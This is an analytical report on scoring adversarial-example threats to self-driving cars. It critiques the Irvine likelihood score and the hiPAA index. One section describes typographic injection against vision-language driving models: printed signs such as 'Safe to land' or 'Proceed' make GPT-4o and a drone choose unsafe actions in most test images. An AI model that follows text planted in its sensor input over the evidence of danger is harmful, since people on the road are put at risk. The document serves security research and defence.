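# Rating the threat of adversarial examples in autonomous systems, and the case for a common robustness metric

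## What is being rated: adversarial examples, impact and deployability

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. A well-known case is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers on it, which people still recognize but an image classifier may label as a different sign. Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones rely on such models to work out what is around them, so an altered input can in principle lead to a missed sign or a collision.

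In an early case, researchers showed in 2004 that altered messages could evade spam filters. About a decade later, Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images and coined the term "adversarial examples". In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers in the field between 2021 and July 2024. The attacks they describe cannot all matter equally to someone who runs a fleet of cars, and several groups have proposed scores to sort them. Most combine an attack's impact, meaning the harm that follows if it works, with a rating of how easily a person could carry it out.

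### The altered input

To a computer, an image is a long list of numbers, x, one for the brightness of each pixel in each colour. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, δ, and the model receives

x̃ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The condition on the right keeps the alteration δ small by limiting its size, ‖δ‖ₚ, to at most ε. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe the attack as a search for an input within ε of the original on which the model fails. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

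The subscript p determines how the size of δ is measured. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single value. With p = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the two images, and "p = 0" is shorthand for the number of altered pixels. A common limit is ε = 0.03 with p = ∞. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this means no pixel changes by more than 3% of the full range, which few people would notice.

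The bound ε is meant to keep changes to an image imperceptible, but it does this badly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, note that these norms do not match human perception. They suit stickers even less, because a sticker changes a small patch of the image a lot. The limits on a sticker are its size, its position and the colours a printer can produce.

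### Digital and physical attacks

A digital attack changes the data a model receives, such as the pixels of an image file. A physical attack changes the scene or the sensor signal. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, and its examples of physical attacks include road signs, flashlights, textures projected onto a traffic sign, and patches that look like stains on the road.

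A digital attacker controls every pixel exactly. The review by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, collects typical success rates for digital methods: 65–85% for the fast gradient sign method, which computes its alteration in one step, and 90–99% for projected gradient descent, which refines the alteration over many steps. Methods that change only one to five pixels reach 30–70%. Researchers first evaluated many of these methods on general image collections, so the figures are a poor guide to how often the attacks would succeed in traffic.

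A physical adversarial example has to keep working as the car approaches, while distance, angle and light change and the camera adds its own distortions. Some stop working as soon as someone prints or photographs them, and researchers call the share that fails in this way the destruction rate. Researchers disagree about how much of the threat remains under these conditions. Eykholt and colleagues fooled a classifier by putting stickers on real stop signs. Lu and colleagues replied in 2017 that printed attack signs worked only within some range of distances and angles, and did not reliably fool object detectors, which have to find the sign in a whole scene before they can label it. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues take the threat seriously, arguing that Lu's set-up was simple and that later methods cope better with changes of viewpoint. Both positions are compatible with the same facts, since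 an attack can be real and still work only from certain spots on the road.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and parameters. Few real attackers would know this much, but according to NIST, the main reason to study these attacks is to test a system against the worst possible adversary. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows only what an outsider can see. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between.

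Sources draw the line between grey-box and black-box attacks differently. NIST counts an attack as black-box even if the attacker can send inputs to the model and read its answers. Zhang and colleagues call that grey-box, though they acknowledge that it is traditionally called black-box. They reserve "black-box" for an attacker who never touches the target and instead builds the attack on a substitute model, hoping it will transfer. A rating scheme that gives points for "black-box" may therefore give them for quite different amounts of work. NIST reports that recent query-based methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can send a thousand images to a cloud service in an afternoon, but sending them to the camera system of one particular car is harder and may require buying the car.

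### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. Papers report this number most prominently, and its meaning depends on what the researchers counted as an attempt, which could be a separate image, a drive past a sign, or a single frame of video.

An attack's 40% success rate looks the same in a table whether it was measured over frames or over whole drives, but the two results mean different things. Suppose a camera films a sign at 20 frames a second for three seconds, producing 60 frames. If the attack succeeds in 40% of frames, the model still reads the sign correctly in 36 of them. Whether the car stops then depends on how its software combines the frames, and on whether the 24 bad ones were scattered or came in one unbroken run just before the junction. If the attack succeeds in 40% of drives, the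 model misses the sign altogether in two drives out of five.

### From sensor to steering wheel

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a systematic review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes the standard design of an autonomous vehicle as a chain of modules. First, perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a stop sign 40 metres ahead or a cyclist on the right. Planning uses this description to work out where the car is, predict how other road users will move and choose a path. Control then carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

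Each module treats the output of the one before it as correct. If perception misses the stop sign, planning won't plan a stop, and control will correctly follow that plan and keep the car at speed. A few stickers could therefore cause a crash without anyone tampering with the brakes.

The sensors differ in their strengths and in how they can be attacked. Cameras are cheap and capture detail, but altered images can fool the models that interpret them. LiDAR builds a three-dimensional cloud of points by timing the return of laser pulses, but an attacker with a laser can add points for an object that does not exist. Radar works in fog and rain but captures less detail. Many vehicles combine several sensors, so a pedestrian the camera misses may still appear in the LiDAR data. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers can then target the rule for reconciling the sensors' data, and find that few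 studies have examined it. Some makers do not combine sensor types; Tesla, for example, relies on cameras without LiDAR or radar.

An error in perception does not always affect how the vehicle drives. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) points out that a lane detector can be off by more than 20 pixels while the car still keeps to the centre of its lane, provided the detected lines run parallel to the real ones. A component-level result, which concerns one model's output, is therefore different from a system-level result, which concerns what the whole vehicle does. The most demanding system-level evidence comes from a closed-loop test, in which, unlike in a replayed recording, the vehicle's actions change what its sensors record next.

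### Six tasks and their measures

Perception is itself a bundle of tasks, and researchers score each one differently.

| Task | What the model produces | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | One label for an image | Accuracy: the share of images with the right label |
| Object detection | A box and a label for each object | Mean average precision (mAP): correct detections weighed against false and missed ones, averaged over object types |
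| Segmentation | A label for every pixel | Mean intersection over union (mIoU): the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over labels |
| Depth estimation | A distance for every pixel | Root mean squared error or relative error: lower is better |
| Lane detection | The lines that bound each lane | F1 score: one number from the share of detected lanes that are real and the share of real lanes that the model detects |
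| LiDAR detection | A box in three dimensions for each object | Average precision, with overlap in three dimensions |

Even within a row, the details vary. A detector's box rarely matches the true one exactly, so a benchmark has to set how much overlap counts as a hit. The driving benchmark KITTI, on its page *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, requires 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. The lane benchmark TuSimple checks a lane point by point, while CULane treats the lane as a strip several pixels wide and measures overlap, according to the survey *Monocular Lane Detection Based on Deep Learning* (2024). For LiDAR, *GraphBEV++* (2026) uses mAP and a composite detection score on the nuScenes dataset, and on Waymo's data it uses a version of mAP that also weighs the accuracy of each object's heading. Depth estimation varies most. *A Systematic Literature Review on Deep Learning-based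 Depth Estimation in Computer Vision* (2025) found 29 different measures in use, and the most common, root mean squared error, made up only 18% of the uses.

Task-specific measures are enough to show which of two lane detectors is better, but not which of two attacks on different tasks is worse. Suppose one attack cuts a detector's mAP from 60 to 40 and another raises a depth model's average error from two metres to five. One change is in a percentage and the other in a length, and there is no conversion rate between them. *UV-M3TL* (2026), which presents a single model for several driving tasks, can average its accuracies into one figure on a dataset where every task is classification. On another dataset, where the tasks are detection, segmentation and lane finding, it lists separate measures. Image classification has a settled measure for attacks, robust accuracy (the share of inputs a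 model still gets right when each may come under attack within stated limits), but that also requires an output that is simply right or wrong.

### Risk, and what a grade can do

Engineers usually define risk by two factors, how bad an event would be and how likely it is. If an event has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost a million euros, the expected loss is 20,000 euros a year. This calculation works because probabilities and euros are both measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be twice another.

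Assessors often don't have the numbers and use grades instead, such as low, medium and high, or 1 to 5. These scales are ordinal, meaning they only put things in order. Many schemes still multiply the grades. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that this multiplication has no meaning because the numbers are only names for the classes. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), on risk scores in computer security, illustrates the problem by renaming the grades 1 to 5 as A to E, which makes it clear that a product such as B times C is undefined.

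Multiplying ordinal grades for impact and likelihood can produce a ranking that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels. If one attack has impact 3 and likelihood 1, and a second has 2 and 2, the products are 3 and 4, so the second attack looks worse. Changing the label of the top grade from 3 to 5 preserves the order of the grades, which is all that matters on an ordinal scale. But the products are now 5 and 4, so the first attack looks worse.

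Grades can also hide differences in size. Krisper repeats an example from Cox, a long-standing critic of risk matrices, about two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably earn the top grade for frequency. The one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when one of its two factors tends to fall as the other rises. This may well be true of attacks on vehicles, if the most harmful ones are also the hardest to carry out.

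Likelihood is also hard to estimate for adversarial examples. A manufacturer can use repair records to estimate how often a brake hose bursts, but there are hardly any records of adversarial examples on the road. The prominent real-world cases that NIST describes come from face recognition, phishing pages and malware. Most rating schemes therefore judge how easy an attack is instead of how likely it is. Deployability is how little effort, skill and equipment an attack needs on a real road. Feasibility is broader and also includes the knowledge, access and time the attacker needs. A scheme combines such ratings with impact to produce the attack's threat level.

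Some evidence supports the weight given to ease of deployment. NIST cites a study in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Phishing is very different from driving, and a criminal after money has different motives from someone who wants a car to crash, but the case suggests that people use the simplest method that works.

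### A pixel attack and a poster

Two hypothetical attacks target the same car's camera model. The first alters pixels after the camera has captured them. It hides a stop sign from the model in 99% of attempts, but requires access to the car's computer. The second is a roadside poster that hides the sign in 40% of attempts and requires only a printer.

The pixel attack has a much higher success rate than the poster, 99% compared with 40%. But the number of missed signs also depends on the number of attempts, so the poster causes more of them if people try it more than about 2.5 times as often. Given what each attack requires, the difference in attempts is plausibly much larger than that. The poster also stays up. If 1,000 cars with this model pass it in a day, it hides the sign from 400 of them, assuming that the 40% refers to passing cars and not to photographs in a laboratory.

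The poster is not necessarily the greater threat. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues point out that digital attacks could travel through over-the-air software updates or messages between vehicles. An attacker who got in that way might reach every car of the same make at once, at whatever moment would do the most damage. But an attacker with that much control over a car's computer might be able to send false commands directly to the brakes, without an adversarial example. It is then unclear how much of the harm to attribute to the pixel attack.

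Access, the number of attempts, the number of cars within reach and the harm per missed sign can each reverse the ranking, and none of them follows from the figures 99 and 40.

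## The Irvine score: how likely an attack is to be used

Whether the poster or the pixel attack does more harm depends partly on how many people try each one. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) of the University of California, Irvine, set out to score physical attacks on self-driving cars by their "daily-life risk", which they define as the likelihood that someone will use the attack in real life. Unlike the usual definition of risk, theirs leaves out how much harm the attack would do.

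Chakraborty and Chen's motivating example is a laser attack. Researchers have achieved high success rates with lasers, but the equipment includes a function generator, an oscilloscope, a camera-tracking system and a motorised mount. It costs around $10,000, is hard to carry and is visible to everyone on the street. They conclude that attackers are less likely to use this attack, regardless of its success rate.

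### From 56 papers to eight scores

Chakraborty and Chen surveyed the physical attacks on vehicle perception that researchers reported from 2017 to 2023. They found 56 papers and sorted the attacks into eight types. By going through the steps an attacker would have to take, they arrived at seven metrics:

- the attacker's knowledge of the system (white-box, grey-box or black-box)
- effectiveness, usually the attack success rate
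- robustness to changes in weather, light and other conditions
- deployability
- stealthiness, or how hard the attack is to notice
- the attacker's cost in money
- evaluation level: whether researchers tested the attack on one component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle

So far they have scored only deployability, stealthiness and cost, which they call the most direct of the seven. The formula is

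Risk(A) = P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = ∏ P(A | Rᵢ).

P(A | Rᵢ) is the likelihood that an attacker uses attack A, given A's rating on metric i, and ∏ multiplies these likelihoods together. For deployability and stealthiness, High counts as 1, Medium as 2/3 and Low as 1/3. For cost, Low counts as 1, Medium as 2/3 and High as 1/3, because lower-cost attacks are more attractive to attackers.

| Attack type | What the attacker does | Deployability | Stealthiness | Cost | Score |
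|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | Puts up a picture of a road object, such as a pedestrian | High (1) | High (1) | Low (1) | 1 |
| Patch | Attaches a specially designed sticker or poster to a road object | High (1) | Medium (2/3) | Low (1) | 0.67 |
| Camouflage | Covers a whole object, such as a car, with a pattern | Medium (2/3) | Medium (2/3) | Low (1) | 0.44 |
| 3D object | Makes an object in a misleading shape | High (1) | High (1) | High (1/3) | 0.33 |
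| Electromagnetic interference | Disturbs the timing circuits of a LiDAR | Low (1/3) | Low (1/3) | Medium (2/3) | 0.07 |
| Light projection | Projects a figure into the scene, or shines light at the lens | Low (1/3) | Low (1/3) | High (1/3) | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | Aims a beam at a camera or LiDAR | Low (1/3) | Low (1/3) | High (1/3) | 0.04 |
| Sound | Disturbs the sensor that steadies the camera image | Low (1/3) | Low (1/3) | High (1/3) | 0.04 |

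The printed image comes first because anyone with a printer can make one and because it can pass for a roadside advertisement. A camera-only model may mistake a poster of a person for a pedestrian, and the car may then stop abruptly. A patch is just as cheap and easy to put up, but its noise-like pattern looks out of place. Camouflage looks just as odd and takes more work because it has to cover the entire object.

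### Why the likelihoods do not simply multiply

Chakraborty and Chen justify the multiplication on the grounds that the metrics affect the likelihood of use independently. The chance that several independent events all happen is indeed the product of their separate chances. But the formula concerns a single event, the use of attack A, and several pieces of evidence about it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

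P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A) × P(R₁, …, Rₙ | A) / P(R₁, …, Rₙ).

Suppose the metrics are independent of one another both overall and in the cases where someone uses A. Both joint probabilities then split into products, and each ratio P(Rᵢ | A) / P(Rᵢ) equals P(A | Rᵢ) / P(A). The result is

P(A | R₁, …, Rₙ) = P(A)^(1−n) × ∏ P(A | Rᵢ).

P(A) is the likelihood that an attack will be used, before considering the metrics. With three metrics, the Irvine formula is missing a factor of 1/P(A)². Because P(A) can differ between attacks, omitting this factor can change the order of the scores as well as their values. If P(A) were the same for every attack, only the values would change.

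For example, suppose an attack has a starting likelihood of 0.1, and each of its three grades alone would raise this to 0.2. Each grade doubles the likelihood, so together they raise it to 0.8. A second attack starts at 0.3, and its grades don't change this. The Irvine formula gives 0.2³ = 0.008 for the first attack and 0.3³ = 0.027 for the second. It ranks the second attack higher, although the first is more than twice as likely.

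Each value could also be read as the chance that one particular obstacle (the effort, the risk of being seen, or the price) does not deter a would-be attacker. Multiplying then makes sense, because if the obstacles work independently, the product is the chance that none of them stops the attacker. Chakraborty and Chen do not define their values this way, but this interpretation fits their reasoning about the laser rig.

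Even on this reading, the obstacles would have to be independent, but they overlap. Chakraborty and Chen's definition of deployability includes the materials and expertise an attack needs, while cost includes buying tools and hiring people, so the laser rig loses points twice for the same equipment. In their table, seven of the eight attack types, all except the patch, also have the same grade for deployability as for stealthiness.

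Overlap between attackers' abilities can change a score a lot. Suppose a third of would-be attackers could aim the laser, a third could keep it hidden and a third could afford it. If these abilities are independent, one attacker in 27 has all three, which gives the table's 0.04. If the same people have all three, the figure is one in three, and the laser scores the same as the 3D object. The true figure is probably in between, since a well-funded group can buy both equipment and skill.

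### How much the ranking depends on 2/3 and 1/3

Chakraborty and Chen call their values subjective and say that finding the real ones would take a user study. They claim only that a higher value means a more likely attack, so the values are ordinal.

The values assigned to the grades affect the order of only one pair of attacks in this table, camouflage and the 3D object. If a middling grade is worth M and an unfavourable one L, with 1 > M > L > 0, the printed image scores 1, the patch M, camouflage M², the 3D object L, interference L²M, and the last three attacks L³ each. Camouflage ranks higher than the 3D object only when M² is greater than L. With M = 2/3 and L = 1/3, camouflage scores 0.44 and the 3D object 0.33, but with M = 0.7 and L = 0.5, they score 0.49 and 0.50, which reverses their order.

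The affected pair decides third place, which matters because Chakraborty and Chen mainly recommend focusing on the top three. Their summary for policymakers, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* (2024), again refers to eight attack types, but its table lists only seven, leaving out the 3D object. The summary also gives no scores, so policymakers can't see how close third and fourth place were.

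The grades matter more than the numbers assigned to them. Chakraborty and Chen rate the 3D object's cost as High, using a complex 3D-printed attack as their example. A simpler object might rate Medium, which would raise the score to 0.67, level with the patch. They rate the patch's deployability as High because placing a sticker is easy, but their definition also counts expertise, and designing a patch that works requires it. With a Medium grade, the patch would fall to 0.44, level with camouflage. Light projection has the same cost grade as a $10,000 laser rig, although ordinary projectors cost a few hundred dollars. With a Low cost grade, it would score 0.11 and move above interference.

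None of these changes would move the printed image from first place, or bring the laser near the top if the formula stays as it is. The division between attacks a person can print and attacks that need special equipment is therefore much more reliable than the ranking within each group.

### What the three metrics leave out

An attacker presumably cares whether an attack works, but the score does not yet include effectiveness. Suppose the printed image gets an effectiveness factor of 1/3, because many cars would check the camera against LiDAR, and the patch gets a 1. The printed image then scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33 and the patch scores 0.67 × 1 = 0.67, so the patch now ranks higher. These effectiveness grades are hypothetical but not extreme.

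Adding the attacker's knowledge as a metric could reverse the order again. A printed image requires no knowledge of the model, so it would score 1. Designers of patches typically use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's output. In a white-box attack, the knowledge needed to calculate these would give the patch a score of 1/3. The patch's overall score would then fall to 0.22, below the printed image's 0.33. The top of the ranking can therefore change each time Chakraborty and Chen add a metric they have already named.

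The scores would also shrink as metrics are added. An attack graded Medium on every metric scores 0.30 with three metrics and 0.06 with seven, even though it is no less likely to be used. Evaluation level does not belong in the product. Whether researchers have tested an attack on a whole car affects how confident an assessor can be in the other grades, but more testing gives an attacker little reason to choose that attack.

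The score deliberately leaves out impact, and the policy summary makes this omission easy to overlook. It calls laser attacks very dangerous but lists them under "Lower Overall Risk", a label that readers could easily take to include harm. Even if the scores were real probabilities, a laser attack that did more than 27 times as much harm as a printed image would have the higher expected harm.

A user study could improve some grades more easily than others. Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, examined whether human drivers can detect such attacks and how they expect the car to react. A similar study could replace a stealthiness grade with the share of people who notice the attack. An attacker's willingness to spend $10,000 would be harder to survey, because attackers are unlikely to answer a questionnaire.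 Chakraborty and Chen planned to run a user study, add the other four metrics and extend the score to cyberattacks, but they do not appear to have published any of this since.

### Do real attackers use adversarial examples?

The score ranks attacks from the research literature only against one another, but someone who wants to cause a crash has other options. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that these are usually better. Its best-known example is the stop sign. Making a subtly altered sign takes effort and expertise, and the sign may not work on the model in a real car. Knocking the sign over, which people already do, is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle.

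Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real product or service that an attacker could fool only with a change no human could detect, and found no compelling example. Pirates who stream a boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will accept visible changes. Designers have to make cars safe when a sign is missing even if nobody attacks them, because wind blows signs over and some junctions lack the signs they should have.

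Under the Irvine grades, a knocked-over sign would score High for deployability and Low for cost. With Medium stealthiness, it would get 0.67, the same as a patch. The table leaves it out because it covers only attacks on the vehicle's perception models. If vandalism is just as easy as using a patch and more reliable, fewer people will bother with patches, and no metric in the Irvine score reflects that.

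Vandalism has some disadvantages for an attacker compared with adversarial stickers. A missing stop sign endangers human drivers too, and someone is likely to report it. Stickers that leave the sign readable to people may stay up for weeks and affect only automated cars. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may last longer and be easier to deny. Someone who wanted to harm one particular manufacturer's cars would have a reason to prefer such an attack.

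In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They also ran the phishing study that NIST cites, in which attackers relied on simple image edits. Most of the web pages that had confused the commercial detector were unlike anything in its training data. Their explanation is that an attacker chooses the cheapest strategy that achieves the goal.

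This supports Chakraborty and Chen's decision to score cost and ease, but it also shows how little evidence they had. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences in machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Most counted queries to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the third-placed team submitted first and the winner last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

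Later work has not settled how likely attacks are to be used. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. One problem it notes is that academics staged some of the attacks without malice, so it remains unclear who would carry them out in earnest. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) takes such cases more seriously. In one, attackers used leaked information about a detector made by the security company Proofpoint to train a substitute model, then designed adversarial examples against the substitute. The paper finds that attackers commonly start by finding a way to query the model without limit and get feedback.

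An attacker who doesn't use gradients can still do harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, but otherwise follows much the same strategy as a gradient-based attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection.

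Nearly all this evidence comes from fields other than driving, where defenders keep logs. Incidents on the road may be rare, or investigators may not recognise them, because a car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker looks much like one that misses it because of glare. Apruzzese and colleagues consider whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)". The evidence is a reason to rank simple attacks above elaborate ones, but it isn't enough to estimate how often anyone will use even the simplest on a car.

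### Printed text and vision-language models

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The model might describe the scene, explain what matters in it and then choose an action such as "stop". Because the model can read text in the scene, that text can influence its answer.

Researchers first saw this weakness in CLIP, an earlier model that matches images with captions, and later found it to be widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models tested on the SCAM benchmark by 26% on average. In *Towards Transferable Attacks Against Vision-LLMs in Autonomous Driving with Typography*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied the problem in traffic scenes, distinguishing text on the background, such as streets, buildings and bus stops, from text on moving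 things, such as vehicles and pedestrians. Added text changed the image less than two gradient-based attacks did, but it reduced the share of exactly correct answers to 7%, compared with 35–37% for those attacks. The gradient-based attacks did more damage on two measures of how similar the wording was, but these may be poor measures of safety because a wrong answer can differ from the right one by a single word.

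Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) went on to physical tests in *CHAI*. Their attacker puts a readable sign in view of a car or drone and has no access to the vehicle. The attack is black-box, but the attacker can query the model in advance and knows its general instructions. The researchers tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller model whose parameters are public. They used DriveLM, in which a model answers a series of questions about a road scene before choosing an action, and a small robotic vehicle in a corridor. In the corridor, a second vehicle blocked the robot's way, so the right command was to stop, and the sign was meant to make the model proceed.

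The table gives the share of images in which the model issued the command the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Without the sign | With the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, images not used to design the sign | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| DriveLM, images not used to design the sign | InternVL2.5 | 33% | 51% |
| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
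| Robot, sign on the vehicle ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 54% |
| Robot, sign beside the route | InternVL2.5 | 17% | 42% |

On DriveLM, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's command in a third of the images even without the sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without the sign but was much easier to mislead with it, perhaps because it reads text better. In one robot test, its output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed.

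The robot figures come from photographs taken under varied conditions, so they measure the model's commands, not completed drives. Burbano and colleagues ran a closed-loop test with a simulated drone. The drone always landed on the safer of two roofs when there was no sign, but it chose the other roof in 92% of runs when that roof had a sign reading "Safe to land".

Chakraborty and Chen's survey ended in 2023 and has no category for such signs, so this report scores them itself, using the survey's three metrics and values. Deployability is High (1) because the attacker only has to put up a printed sign. Cost is Low (also 1). Stealthiness is Medium (2/3) because the sign may look like an ordinary notice, but passers-by can read it and wonder what it is for. The product is 0.67, the same as the patch's score.

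The result depends entirely on the stealthiness grade. If people assume a sign reading "Proceed" is part of some roadworks, the grade is High and the score is 1, the same as the printed image's, but if they quickly take such signs down, the grade is Low and the score is 0.33. Burbano and colleagues also misled the model with text in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so the right grade may depend on which languages passers-by can read.

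Access to the model favours the attacker, because any paying customer could use GPT-4o and test signs on it before going near a road. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* found this kind of repeated feedback in its cases, and it is hard to get from an ordinary car's camera system. Signs designed on one set of DriveLM images misled GPT-4o just as often on new ones, so the attacker can also reuse the design work. In the DriveLM tests where the attacker wanted the car to proceed, a sign with the right wording but no work on its appearance succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 84% for the full method.

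The meaning of the words may not be the only reason that text misleads a model. In a 2026 contest on misleading driving models, one entry blurred important objects and added strings of characters to the images. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) states that meaningless strings worked better than real words, which suggests that they distracted the model. Burbano and colleagues found that the choice of words mattered more than their appearance. Both results may be right, since a sign that has to produce one particular command needs meaningful text, while clutter may be enough to make a model's answers worse. However, the contest entry was a digital attack, and an attacker on a real road cannot blur objects such as pedestrians.

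Defences could also make the attack less effective. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that compares text with the rest of the scene. In a simulated drone landing, an unprotected model followed a "Safe to land" sign to a roof with people on it. The protected system detected the people, classified the sign as misleading and chose another roof. If a sign told a car to proceed, the car could likewise check for an obstacle in its path, but it would have less to check a false direction against at an empty junction.

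The score also does not reflect how many vehicles are vulnerable. *Extended to Reality* (2026), which studies instructions on posters, whiteboards and stickers, includes autonomous vehicles among its possible targets, but only where a model of this kind interprets the camera images. A car whose perception models do not turn text into commands would not follow the sign's instruction. The sign scores 0.67 regardless of how many cars use models that do.

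## Rating attacks from their published results

The Irvine score does not yet count how well an attack works, although that is the main thing a paper on a new attack reports. Several surveys start from these published results instead. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) assessed 94 physical attacks for effectiveness, stealthiness, and robustness to real-world conditions. *Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) began with the same three criteria. A later version of that survey added three more and combined all six into one number, hiPAA ("hexagonal indicator of Physical Adversarial Attack").

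### Six scores in one sum

Each of the six parts runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score is better for the attacker:

- **Effectiveness** is the relative loss of accuracy, 1 − Acc′/Acc, where Acc is the model's accuracy without the attack and Acc′ its accuracy under attack. One early patch cut a person detector's accuracy from 1.00 to 0.28, so it scores 0.72.
- **Robustness** is a count out of six. For attacks on person detectors, an attack earns a sixth of a point for each change its designers prepared it for: a different model, lighting, background, distance, viewing angle or rotation.
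- **Stealthiness** comes from a user study in which people rated images on a five-point scale.
- **Aesthetics** is a human rating of how socially acceptable the object looks, which matters most for clothing.
- **Practicability** is a human rating of how easy the attack is to use in the real world.
- **Economics** reflects cost, with the cheapest attacks close to 1. Where a paper gives no cost, Wei and colleagues estimate it from experience.

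The total is a weighted sum:

hiPAA = 0.3 × effectiveness + 0.2 × robustness + 0.2 × stealthiness + 0.1 × aesthetics + 0.1 × practicability + 0.1 × economics.

The table shows the three attacks with the highest totals in the survey's tables, followed by four others.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Eff. | Rob. | Ste. | Aes. | Pra. | Eco. | hiPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMarkings | Puts small stickers on the road to mislead a lane detector | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
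| AdvCaT | Wears patterned clothing to hide from a person detector | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| OAP | Sticks a patch on an object to distort its estimated distance | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| RP₂+ | Puts a printed pattern on a traffic sign | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| SLAP | Projects a pattern onto a stop sign | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
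| InvisPerturb | Lights a scene to exploit the way a camera records an image row by row | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| AdvPatch | Places a printed patch beside an object | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.65 |

Wei and colleagues weighted each part by how important they consider it. The same three attacks still rank highest if all six parts count equally, with scores of 0.87, 0.86 and 0.82.

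The inputs to the component scores are a bigger problem. Wei and colleagues report that RP₂+ succeeded in about 85% of attempts indoors but only 72.5% or 63.5% outdoors, depending on the variant. Its effectiveness score of 0.85 matches the indoor result. Using 0.635 instead would lower its total from 0.75 to 0.68. SLAP has an effectiveness score of 0.99, but its success rate in a test with moving vehicles on a private road was given only as "over 77%". A large patch against segmentation models scores 1.00, although according to the survey the attack became much weaker in the real world.

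The robustness score does not correct for this, because it counts the conditions an attack's designers tried to handle, not how well the attack worked in them. An attack that works half the time at a new angle can earn the same credit as one that always works.

Aesthetics and stealthiness also overlap. Of the 23 attacks on general image classifiers, 16 have the same score for both. An attack's appearance therefore has a combined weight of up to 0.3, as much as whether the attack works. There seems to be no good reason to score attractiveness separately when the attack is a sticker on a road sign.

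hiPAA also does not settle disagreements with other schemes. A laser-pointer attack on image classifiers scores 0.77, well above AdvPatch, whereas the Irvine ranking puts laser attacks last. Much of the difference comes from the equipment each group assumed. A laser pointer is cheap, but Chakraborty and Chen based their cost grade on a more expensive rig.

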